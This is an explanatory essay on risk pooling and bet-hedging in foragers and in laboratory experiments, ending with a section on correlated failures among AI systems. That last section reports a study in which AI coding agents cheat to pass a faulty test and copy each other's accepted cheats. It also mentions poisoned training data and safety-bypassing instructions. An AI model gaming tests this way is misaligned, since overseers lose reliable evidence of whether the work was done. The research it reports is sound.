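*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes bet-hedging, which lowers the average number of offspring in exchange for steadier growth, from insurance, which raises that average. A small bird, for example, insures itself by storing more fat when winter nights vary more in temperature, and sharing food within a camp is also mainly insurance.

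In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) used simulations to test when selection would favour risk-taking. Each of up to 5,000 individuals inherited a probability of choosing a gamble over a safe option. The safe option paid 1.8 units, and the gamble paid 0.2 or 3.8 with equal chance, an average of 2. Individuals made one, two, five or ten choices in a season, and their number of offspring depended on their total payoff. The simulations ran for 2,000 seasons and varied in how far gamblers shared the same luck, from independent outcomes to identical ones.

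When each person's luck was independent, nearly everyone evolved to gamble, even if they chose only once and half of them had hardly any offspring as a result. When everyone had the same luck, whether they evolved to gamble depended on how many times they chose. The table uses their formula to calculate the gamble's long-run value in this case.

| Choices before reproduction | Gamble, per choice | Safe option, per choice |
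|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.80 |

Someone who gambles ten times seldom has bad luck every time, so his lifetime total is fairly steady even if everyone else has the same luck on each occasion. With ten choices per lifetime, the simulated populations gambled nearly all the time, however correlated luck was between individuals.

For a single choice, Starrfelt and Kokko's approximation gives the gamble a long-run value of 2 − 0.81*R*, where *R* is the correlation between individuals. The safe option is better when *R* is above about 0.25. But a forager chooses what to hunt thousands of times, and Haaland and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging is unlikely to influence small, frequent foraging decisions. They expect it to matter more for rare decisions, such as whether and where to migrate.

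This result differs from the prey example, in which safe prey wins whenever all hunts fail together. Haaland and colleagues add up the payoffs before reproduction, so a good day fully makes up for a bad one, whereas in the prey example each day's food has diminishing returns. Hunger can therefore make a camp cautious when its hunting days are correlated, even if the correlation has no effect on a type's growth from one generation to the next.

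Together, the two models suggest that people who share food should be bold about daily hunting, when their luck is mostly independent, and careful about decisions that commit the whole camp for a long time. A drought that lasts for years is a risk of the second kind, because it makes the results of thousands of hunts depend largely on one piece of bad luck. The simulated individuals did not share food, so this conclusion is also an inference.

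### Who benefits from a hunter's boldness

A sharer bears only one *N*th of his gamble's risk but also keeps only that fraction of its gain. Sharpe and Tani, in *Size matters*, describe the same problem in an insurance syndicate. As the syndicate grows, it behaves increasingly as if it were indifferent to risk, provided that its payoffs are unrelated to its members' other income, but each member's share of the reward shrinks.

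Dilution doesn't reverse a choice between two kinds of hunting that take equal effort, because the hunter keeps the same share of either catch, but it does weaken selection. In a pool of six where the others hunt safe prey, a member who switches to risky prey gains 0.022 points, or 1.3%, and so does each of his five companions. If the number of offspring is proportional to points, a rare disposition to take this gamble would become about three and a half times as common, relative to the alternative, over 100 generations. In a pool of 30 the gain is only about 0.5%, so selection would act more slowly.

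A little extra effort can therefore cancel the hunter's advantage. If hunting risky prey takes extra effort equivalent to losing 0.04 points, the pool still benefits, since its six members gain 0.13 points between them. But the hunter loses 0.04 and gains only 0.022, so selection would act against him. Kin selection could reverse this if his average relatedness to the other five were above about 0.16. This threshold is below the average of 0.25 among Ache families who tended to share a fire, but above the 0.08 among other pairs of families.

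Sharing also makes it more tempting not to hunt at all. If five people bring in safe prey and the sixth stays in camp, each of the six gets 2.5 units. The idle man has 1.58 points instead of 1.73, so he loses only 9% by skipping a whole day's work, while a lone forager who did the same would eat nothing.

Winterhalder describes simple simulations by the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones in which a group's average harvest fell sharply when active hunters decided to stop hunting. Good hunters gained little by leaving the group, because idle members could follow them.

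Giving the hunter a somewhat larger share can improve his incentive without weakening the insurance much. With the unequal Hadza shares described earlier, a hunter's family in a camp of eight families keeps 24% of the meat, almost twice what it would keep under equal division, but its supply varies only slightly more.

Successful hunters may also earn status, which is another incentive. In Blurton Jones's account, people who don't hunt have a selfish reason to praise those who do. Hunters don't split their prestige with the pool, so even prestige worth 0.02 points would nearly double the risk-taker's gain in the example.

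But prestige can lead people to take the wrong risks. If only big kills impress others, all six might pursue risky prey and get 1.76 points each, although they would each get 1.82 if one of them hunted something safer. They might also keep pursuing risky prey when their luck is highly correlated. A man who hunts unreliable prey may therefore be responding to the protection of the pool, the rewards of showing off, or both.

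Hintze and colleagues found that competition within small groups favoured caution about rare gambles with large effects, but the individuals in their simulations kept their own winnings. If a group divided its winnings equally, a cautious member would have no more food than a bold one, so caution would lose this advantage.

### Fixed, adjustable and learned attitudes

A pool of six can shrink to two within a few weeks if families disperse or stop sharing. Someone who always hunted risky prey would do well in the larger pool and badly in the smaller one. Robson and Robalino show that adjustable types outgrow fixed ones when conditions change, and this result applies here if pool size is treated as one of those conditions.

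Suppose that in half of all generations people live alone and in the other half they live in pools of six, and that points stand for relative numbers of offspring. If everyone in a pool chooses alike, the long-run growth factors are:

- 1.73 for a type that always hunts safe prey
- 1.33 for a type that always hunts risky prey
- 1.75 for a type that hunts safe prey when alone and risky prey when sharing

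The adjustable type outgrows the cautious one by about 0.9% a generation, enough to outnumber it by 2.5 to one after 100 generations. This small advantage could disappear if the adjustable type's way of judging when to gamble slowed its growth. The permanently bold type does much worse than either.

Wrongly expecting others to share also does much more harm than wrongly expecting them not to. Suppose a man hunts risky prey because he expects five companions with safe food to share. He gains 0.022 points if they do and loses 0.73 if everyone eats only his own catch, so he should gamble only if he is about 97% sure they will share. With a better gamble, such as 24 units one day in four, he would need to be about 85% sure. People who share might therefore remain cautious until they have good reason to trust their companions, and become cautious again soon after that trust breaks down.

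This makes it harder to explain how risky hunting began. *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* describes the hypothesis that exchange evolved to protect people from the risks of depending on large packages of food, especially from hunting. In the prey example, lone hunters lose by taking risky prey, and people who all bring home the same 3 units gain nothing by pooling, so neither risky hunting nor sharing is useful without the other. But tolerated theft could have started the sharing, since Winterhalder notes that it can make sharing regular without any agreement to repay. Once people could usually get some of each other's surplus, a few could risk hunting less reliable prey, which would have made sharing more valuable to everyone.

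None of this requires people to inherit a liking for gambles. Robson and Robalino argue that selection can build in how much different outcomes are worth, because those values stay the same over many generations, and leave individuals to learn how likely each outcome is where they live. A forager could inherit only ordinary hunger, which makes the first food of the day worth more than the last, and learn from experience or from older people that others will feed him when he fails. He would then hunt boldly because he knew he would still eat, even though he valued the food he ate in the same way as a lone forager.

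If sharing produced a fixed, inherited boldness, people from sharing societies should accept gambles even when they bear the whole result themselves. If they instead learn to adjust their risk-taking to the sharing around them, they should be bold about a harvest that others will share but as cautious as anyone else about a private gamble.

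## What prey choice and experiments show about risk attitudes

The theory predicts that people who pool food will take more personal risk than people who live on their own harvests. It also predicts that people will avoid a risk that strikes everyone together more than an equal risk that strikes each person separately. Evidence on the first prediction comes mostly from what foragers choose to hunt and gather, and evidence on the second comes from laboratory gambles with small sums of money.

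### How the Ache choose their food

In *Foraging Decisions Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers* (1987), Hill, Kaplan and colleagues asked whether the Ache choose foods by how many calories each yields per hour. On nine foraging trips in 1981 and 1982, the researchers weighed the food the Ache brought in and timed their work, recording 611 days of men's foraging and 61 of women's.

Calories per hour predicted prey choices better than anything else. In an earlier study, all 16 foods that the Ache took over four months yielded more calories per hour, once found, than foraging did overall. If each food had an even chance of passing this test, all 16 would pass about once in 65,000 tries. Men with shotguns also ignored the monkeys and small birds that bowhunters took. A shotgun raised a man's average return so much that stopping to chase small prey would have lowered it.

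Hill and colleagues concluded that foragers may be able to avoid hungry days without changing what they pursue if they share widely and their band includes several adult men and women. We should expect this if people pool their food and their luck is mostly independent.

The evidence is indirect because the study did not include any Ache who kept their own food. A lone forager would make the same choices if the foods with the highest average yield were also reliable. The Ache also sometimes walked past foods that were worth taking, and Hill and colleagues said they could not be sure that the Ache were maximizing calories per hour.

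Men's hunting is particularly hard to explain in terms of calories. Men averaged 1,339 calories per hour in the forest. On days when the camp stayed in one place, women averaged 2,804, though over only 12 days of observation. If men could have gathered as quickly as women, they could have brought home more calories by giving up hunting. Sharing alone would not explain why they kept hunting. Hill and colleagues suggest that the nutrients in meat may matter as well as its calories.

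### How risky Ache hunting is

In 2011, Codding, Bliege Bird and Bird compared men's and women's foraging among the Ache, the Meriam and the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. They wanted to know how much each sex's choices exposed children to food shortages. They reported that among the Ache, men's foods provided more energy than women's and varied less. If so, Ache men were not taking extra risks, and their hunting could not be an example of risk-taking encouraged by sharing.

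Koster (2011), in *On the analysis of risk-sensitive foraging*, argued that this result came from a mistake in measuring variation. Codding and colleagues had divided a standard deviation by an average, a common way to compare the riskiness of foods of different sizes. But their averages covered only successful harvests, while their standard deviations described how unevenly families obtained a particular food on the same day.

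Koster, in *An Extended Comment on the Analysis of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Among the Aché*, shows how much this matters with an example of ten families foraging for three days. One family gets 9,000 calories of armadillo on the first day, two families get 5,000 each on the second, and one gets 5,000 on the third. The standard deviation across families averages 2,178 calories a day. Dividing it by the average successful harvest, 6,000 calories, gives 0.36, which makes armadillos look like a steady food. But the families got no armadillo on 26 of the 30 family-days. Including those days, the average is only 800 calories, and the ratio is 2.7.

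Koster preferred to use a family's whole daily harvest, since a family without armadillo may have venison. Ache families brought in about 12,000 calories a day with a standard deviation of 13,243, which is 1.1 times the average. For game alone, the average was 6,583 and the standard deviation 10,932, a ratio of about 1.7. Codding and colleagues had calculated lower ratios for every individual kind of prey, including 0.36 for pacas, a large rodent. Those lower ratios are implausible, because the total from several kinds of prey should normally vary less, relative to its average, than the harvest of any one kind.

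Codding and colleagues replied that it was paradoxical to call Ache hunting very risky when it was reliable enough to supply most of the food. Koster answered that a few large kills can supply most of a band's calories over a month even if half the hunters catch nothing. He agreed that some of the variation arises because people do not look for food every day. Ache women spent only 79 minutes a day acquiring food on these trips, compared with 373 for men.

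Koster is probably right that Ache hunting is riskier than the 2011 comparison suggested, but he takes no position on whether it is as risky as Martu or Meriam hunting. The published figures combine the harvests of everyone in a family, so nobody can separate the men's variation from the women's without more detailed records. Koster also points out that risk depends on the length of a chase, because a hunter who fails to catch a tapir after several hours has less time to find something else than one who fails after a minute, and may go home with nothing.

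Even perfect measurements of this kind would reveal little about the effect of sharing, because men and women in a camp eat from the same pool, and its size can't explain why one sex takes more risk than the other. The Ache trips are also a poor guide to how parents protect children. Many of the men were unmarried, and married couples often left their children at the settlement, bringing fewer than one on average.

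### A laser aimed at one person or at 31

Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino (2024) tested the prediction about shared risk in a laboratory experiment, which Robson and Robalino describe in their survey. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and earned a fixed amount for each one. A laser then fired at a random height, and the subject earned nothing if it hit the stack. A taller stack was worth more but more likely to be hit, and someone who cared only about average earnings would have stacked 25 boxes.

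Every subject did the task alone and in one of three social versions. A stack of a given size had the same chance of surviving in every version.

| Version | What the subject chose | Luck compared with 30 others | Risk taken compared with playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for the group | One stack height for everyone | Identical | Less |
| Shared laser | Own stack, after seeing the others' stacks | Similar | Less |
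| Hanging stack | Own stack, hung from the ceiling, after seeing the others' stacks | Opposite | Slightly more, but not statistically significant |

People playing alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average. Oprea and Robalino converted choices into a measure of risk attitude by assuming that people value an amount of money *x* at *x*ʳ. A person with an *r* of 1 is indifferent to risk, and a lower *r* means more caution. The average *r* was 0.738 for people playing alone and fell by 0.0118 when they chose for the group.

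This drop is statistically significant but very small. With these values of *r*, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth a sure $39.10 to someone playing alone and $38.50 to someone whose luck is shared. Ordinary caution lowers the gamble's value by $10.90 from its average of $50, and sharing the outcome lowers it by another 60 cents. In the task itself, the change is about a fifth of a box. Robson and Robalino say it is similar in size to the difference in risk aversion between men and women.

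If people had fully applied Robson's logarithmic rule to their earnings in the task, they would have stacked as few boxes as possible, since a single shot could leave everyone with nothing. But the subjects had money outside the laboratory, and the fate of 31 people hardly affects the growth of a large population. Robson and Robalino acknowledge that the theory concerns correlation with a large number of other people, but they suggest that evolution may have produced a rule of thumb that also applies to small groups. The experiment tests for such a rule, and its small effect does not show how strongly people would avoid a risk of famine.

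The result also bears on the disagreement about continuous time. Oprea and Robalino proved that if shared risk slows a population's growth, as in Robson's model, selection should make people dislike having their consumption rise and fall with everyone else's. If shared risk doesn't affect growth, as in Robatto and Szentes's model, people should be indifferent to whether their consumption moves with everyone else's. The experiment supports Robson's prediction, provided that people in a small group keep an attitude that evolved in large populations.

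### Concern for others, imitation or dislike of shared luck

Earlier experiments give little support to the idea that people who choose for 30 strangers are careful because they do not want to lose other people's money. Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2005) found in *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?* that people took more risk for an anonymous stranger than for themselves. *Preferences over social risk* reports that people choosing for a small anonymous group were about as cautious as when choosing for themselves, but became more cautious when they knew the other members' attitudes to risk.

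The shared-laser version is a better test, because subjects chose only for themselves and could not harm anyone else. They still took less risk than they did alone, so responsibility for others can't be the whole explanation.

But these subjects could see 30 other stacks and might have copied them. The hanging-stack version tested for this. If the others have each stacked 19 boxes on the floor and the subject hangs 19 from the ceiling, a shot near the floor hits only the others and a shot near the ceiling hits only the subject. Subjects saw the same kind of information about other people's choices as in the shared-laser version, but they were no more cautious than when they played alone. This suggests that similar luck, rather than copying, caused the extra caution.

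A direct comparison between the two versions would strengthen this inference. A significant change in one and an insignificant change in the other do not by themselves show that the changes differ, though it helps that the average change with the hanging stack was in the opposite direction.

The difficulty of the task is another possible explanation. Robson and Robalino mention Oprea's suggestion that apparent risk aversion in experiments may partly reflect the difficulty of combining amounts and probabilities. A screen full of other people's stacks might make the task harder and people more cautious. However, the hanging stack was at least as complicated and did not have this effect.

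### An experiment with the opposite result

In *The Sound of Others*, Crosetto and Filippin (2016) found that people took more risk when their luck was shared. They used an earlier version of the same task, which they had invented. Their 271 subjects, mostly students in Jena, Germany, clicked to collect up to 100 boxes worth 10 cents each. One box contained a bomb that would wipe out their earnings, and a random draw after they had chosen decided which box.

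Some subjects wore earmuffs, and a separate draw for each of them decided the position of the bomb. Others also had separate draws but could hear people around them clicking, and they collected slightly more boxes. In the remaining sessions, subjects could hear the clicks and a single draw applied to everyone in the room. These subjects took much more risk, and fewer than 30% of them collected few enough boxes to count as risk averse. Women accounted for most of the increase.

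Crosetto and Filippin attribute this to people's dislike of earning less than others. Suppose a woman thinks that the person next to her will collect 60 boxes, and she stops at 50. If they share a bomb, there is a 40% chance that both win and she earns less, a 10% chance that only she wins and a 50% chance that both lose. If she also collects 60, she can't earn less than her neighbour. If each has a separate bomb, copying doesn't protect her in this way, because she might still lose while her neighbour wins. The clicks may also have made other people seem bolder than they were, because people notice noise more than silence.

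Nobody in Crosetto and Filippin's experiment wore earmuffs while facing a shared bomb, so it can't show how shared luck affects people who don't know what others are choosing. Oprea and Robalino's subjects saw the actual stacks rather than having to guess from noise. Their experiment also compared each person's choices alone and with others, while Crosetto and Filippin compared different people. These differences may explain the conflicting results. Still, if people have an evolved dislike of shared luck, comparing themselves with their neighbours apparently outweighed it in Jena.

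A third experiment seems at first to support the theory. *Risk attitudes in a social context* (Rohde and Rohde, 2011) reports an experiment with 121 students in sessions of 11. In some questions, a student chose how to allocate money among the other ten. One option gave each of them a separate 30% chance of €20, and €10 otherwise. The other gave €20 to exactly three of the ten, chosen at random, and €10 to the rest. The students clearly preferred the separate chances, and Rohde and Rohde concluded that people prefer independent risks to correlated ones, such as natural disasters and pandemics.

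But fixing the number of winners is very different from exposing everyone to the same disaster. If exactly three people win, one person's success slightly lowers everyone else's chances, so the correlation between any two of them is −0.11. The group always receives a total of €130. If each person has a separate chance, the total varies, with a standard deviation of about €14. The students therefore chose the option with more aggregate risk. They may have thought it fairer to give each person a chance that did not depend on anyone else's luck.

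Rohde and Rohde also asked 28 questions in which students chose gambles for themselves while the other ten received various amounts or gambles. What the others received had only a weak effect on these choices. When students could take a sure €10 instead of a gamble, they did so about 80% of the time overall. Rohde and Rohde had expected a larger effect, because most experiments of this kind find that people care about how their earnings compare with others'.

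### Why people own so few shares

Shares have earned much more on average than safe investments, yet people invest much less in them than their caution about other risks would predict. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, suggest that evolution may help explain it. A market crash hurts most shareholders at once, while many other gambles affect only the person who takes them. If selection made people especially averse to aggregate risk, they should buy fewer shares than their attitudes to private gambles imply.

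In a standard model of investment, doubling a person's risk aversion, as usually measured, halves the proportion of savings they put into shares. By that measure, Oprea and Robalino's subjects had a risk aversion of 0.262 when they chose alone and about 0.274 when they chose for the group. This change would reduce investment in shares by only about 4%, whereas the full logarithmic rule would raise risk aversion to 1 and reduce investment by about 74%.

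The laboratory effect is therefore too small to explain much of the puzzle unless people respond far more strongly when a shared loss threatens their savings. Robson and Orr show that their theory is compatible with low investment in shares, but low investment is weak evidence for it because they set out to explain that observation.

### Whether sharing changes attitudes to risk

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who share more are also more willing to take risks. The Ache studies describe foragers who all belonged to wide sharing pools, and the laboratory subjects kept their own winnings. A proper test would compare people who face similar gambles but get different amounts of protection from sharing.

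In many poor farming villages, neighbours help each other after a bad harvest. A household with reliable neighbours should be more willing to plant a crop that yields more on average but sometimes fails.

This depends on how neighbours treat a household that brought a loss on itself. If they help anyway, their support should encourage risk-taking, but if they blame the household for taking a foolish risk, it may get little protection. Economists know much more about how well villagers cover each other's ordinary losses than about how they respond to self-inflicted ones. Finding that people with many helpers plant riskier crops would not show that support encourages risk-taking, since people who take risks have more reason to look for helpers.

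Ju/'hoansi exchange partnerships could have provided a similar comparison, because some people had far more partners in other camps than others. If having partners to rely on makes people take more risks, those with more partners should have relied more on foods or places that might fail. But good producers attracted more partners, and they might have taken more risks anyway because they were more likely to succeed.

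Offering foragers a choice between a sure amount of food and a gamble would measure their attitudes more directly. To separate an inherited liking for risk from a sensible response to sharing, the experiment would have to give the same people this choice twice, once when they could keep the winnings and once when everyone in camp would divide them. The winnings in the first case would have to stay private, because if campmates could demand a share afterwards, people would treat both choices as gambles with shared food.

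Surveys that compare countries are less suitable. Robson and Robalino cite a survey of risk attitudes and other preferences among 80,000 people in 76 countries, and a related finding that populations whose ancestors separated longer ago differ more in such preferences. But all these people descend from foragers. If nearly all foragers shared food, selection could have produced the same response to sharing everywhere, and a comparison between countries would not detect it. Any differences between countries could also come from culture, wealth or present-day insurance.

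Robson and Samuelson's model suggests that people's dislike of shared risk might be stronger at older ages, and Robson and Robalino call for experiments on this. Such a finding would be stronger evidence for an evolutionary explanation than another small average effect, because concern for others and imitation would not obviously produce an age difference.

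## Whether a diverse population of AI systems would pool risk in the same way

People often give the same work to several AI systems, hoping that one will succeed where another fails. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text. Some are agents, language models that can use tools and act with little supervision. Nobody seems to have compared AI systems with foragers who share food, so any lesson drawn from one about the other is an inference.

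Foragers benefit both from having harvests that fail at different times and from sharing food with those who have none. Diversity provides only the first benefit. Hunters who specialise in different places have less correlated catches, but an unlucky hunter still goes hungry unless others share their food with him.

Suppose that three clinics each rely on an AI system that breaks down on 10% of days:

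- If all three use the same system, they lose it on the same days and can't help each other.
- If they use different systems that fail independently but never lend them, each clinic still goes without on 10% of days. All three go without together on only one day in 1,000.
- If they use different systems and lend them, a clinic goes without only on that one day in 1,000, provided that each system can handle the extra work.

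Food sharing works when harvests are not closely correlated, someone has a surplus, the receiver gains more than the giver loses, and people have some protection against free-riders. These conditions hold to different degrees for AI systems and for the people who rely on them.

### How often language models fail together

A person who averages the answers of several models pools their errors, so the pooling formula applies. If *N* equally accurate models have errors that average zero and correlate at *R*, they are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*R*) independent models. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 555 multiple-choice questions. The correlation averaged 0.285, which made the seven equivalent to about 2.6 independent models.

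Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when he asked them to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The three were therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. His measure is high partly because all forecasters miss the same surprises. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1.

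In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Most of these models are now old, but this pattern gives little reason to expect newer ones to fail more independently.

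The closest test of pooling is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which collected 2.5 million answers to 529 estimation problems from 15 fairly small models. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.59 between different models. A team of 30 copies of one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

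Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of a team's answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Similarly, when nearly every hunter in a camp has failed, sharing equally gives everyone the same amount of food but doesn't increase the total.

Voting has similar limits. The table adds results from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) and *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge.

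| Test | Models voting | Vote correct | Best single model | At least one model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nee and colleagues | 7 | 88.6% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| Bioengineering | 7 | 91.1% | 90.0% | – |

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model simply because it counts weak models as much as strong ones. But if the seven models in the first row kept their accuracies and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 97% of the time, so correlated errors account for most of the shortfall. On Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

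### Hard questions and similar models

Models may fail together because they are alike or because some questions are hard for any model. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. This doesn't prove the models are independent. If all the models in a comparison share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the shared failures to difficulty. In the larger and more varied set of models, some shared structure remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models.

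When all the systems fail on the same question, the cause matters to someone choosing which systems to add. A different model can correct a weakness the others share but may do no better on a question that is hard for every model. The cause makes no difference to someone who needs an answer today, just as a camp goes hungry whether all its hunters failed because of bad weather or because they had learned the same bad method.

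Some pairs of models fail more independently than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6. To see how many patterns two models' writing had in common, they measured how well a compression program could shrink the texts together. They then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance. The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar.

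The company behind a model is a poorer guide to how similar its errors will be to another model's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Buying from two companies may therefore give little protection against shared errors, just as two hunters sent to the same valley are likely to fail on the same days.

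### How contact spreads failures

AI agents increasingly read and build on each other's work, which can make their failures more correlated. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automatic check. He gave them programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. He told them not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they couldn't complete.

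When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If one agent cheats 7% of the time and a second agent then sees its work, at these rates both would cheat about 6.6% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.76 between them. If they were independent, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time.

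Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The proportion who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12% when they warned their neighbours about the faulty test. Contact can therefore spread corrections as well as cheating.

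Copying may not explain all of the difference between neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, without having been shown an example of cheating. The spread of cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem given to the networks.

All the networks used a single model, so they do not show what would happen in a mixed population. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing an accepted cheat. Models like this could slow the spread of cheating. But a quarter of the agents in each network were planted and never cheated, and without warnings they did not stop the spread. Diversity may protect a population better if the members that resist a failure also alert the others.

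### What AI systems could share

A hunter who gives away meat has less left, but an AI system loses almost nothing by sharing a right answer. Recognising the right answer is harder, because a person with 15 conflicting answers may not know which to trust, whereas hungry campmates can see who has meat. On Colombian law, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but voting found the right answer only 84.3% of the time.

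Diversity helps much more when people can check answers, because then one correct answer among many is enough. People can also give more weight to models with a good record. Nee and colleagues did this and were right 96.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best single model.

Computing power and energy are more like meat, because one system's use leaves less for another. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer exam questions to earn energy, which they spent whenever they produced text. An agent with no energy stopped working until another agent donated some. A small gift could therefore help a stopped agent far more than it hurt one with plenty, as with meat given to a hungry family.

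Agents began donating when they were told to maximise the group's energy instead of their own. Some gave away so much that they stopped functioning. A rule that each agent meet its own needs first would have prevented this. The experiment shows that agents can pool a resource when people tell them to, but it doesn't show that a varied population would do so without being told.

Agents also seem to free-ride less when others can see what they do. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents put about 60% of their money into a common fund when others could see their contributions and about 35% when others could not. In the simulated society of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), selfish agents did worst in every setting. Agents that helped only cooperative partners did best when they could easily tell who was selfish, while agents that helped everyone did best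 when this was hard to tell. Language models learn from human writing, so these results may partly reproduce what people do in similar games.

### Pooling among people who rely on AI

Outside such simulations, when an AI system fails, its users or other people it harms bear the loss, rather than the system itself. They can pool that loss through insurance, which moves money from firms whose systems worked to firms whose systems failed. A payment may save a firm that has just had a large loss, while each of the others pays only a modest premium.

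*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation of such a pool. Over 300 days, firms paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million for their losses. The remaining $3.1 million could cover later accidents, but a failure that hit most of the firms at once might exhaust it.

Firms that use AI agents could all be hit by the same failure because they depend on the same few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing. Insurers limit their exposure by capping payouts at low amounts and excluding large failures at a model supplier. Like food sharing within a camp, this insurance covers separate accidents but gives little help with a shock that hits everyone.

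Trout and colleagues suggest covering larger disasters through a mutual fund owned by AI developers, bonds that transfer risk to investors, and government support. Trout's company insures AI risk, so he stands to gain if this market grows. A fund with only a few developers would be a small pool, and its members might suffer losses at the same time. Investors and governments can draw on money from outside the AI industry, much as distant partners can draw on food from outside a hungry camp.

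Insurance has free-rider problems too. Firms may take less care once someone else pays for their mistakes, so Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test AI systems and charge more for risky ones. Insurers could all set better prices if they shared accident records, but each has a reason to keep its own private.

### How far diversity could help

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* makes the case that nobody can fully control a sufficiently powerful AI, so people would be safer deliberately maintaining many different systems that balance and correct one another. This goes further than insurance because it relies on some systems to restrain others, not just on systems failing at different times.

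Diversity among AI systems helps more with some failures than with others. If one company's service goes down, customers can switch to a competitor, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. The backup helps less if both models learned the same misconception from similar text. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human ratings and similar designs could all make models err together, although his experiment can't separate these causes.

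Some attacks and shocks could also affect more than one company. Trout and colleagues list poisoned training data, instructions that bypass many models' safety rules, and flaws in software that nearly all agents use. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss. A court ruling could also make many firms liable at once, even if their systems had nothing in common.

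Agreement between systems is not always harmful. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if every firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and good judges should agree about them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that relying on one algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose and that the objections to it are not decisive in general.

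Agreement among the systems is harmful when they are all wrong. Just as foragers in a drought need a sharing partner outside it, people whose models all fail at once need a backup that doesn't depend on language models, such as older software or staff who can still do the work themselves.
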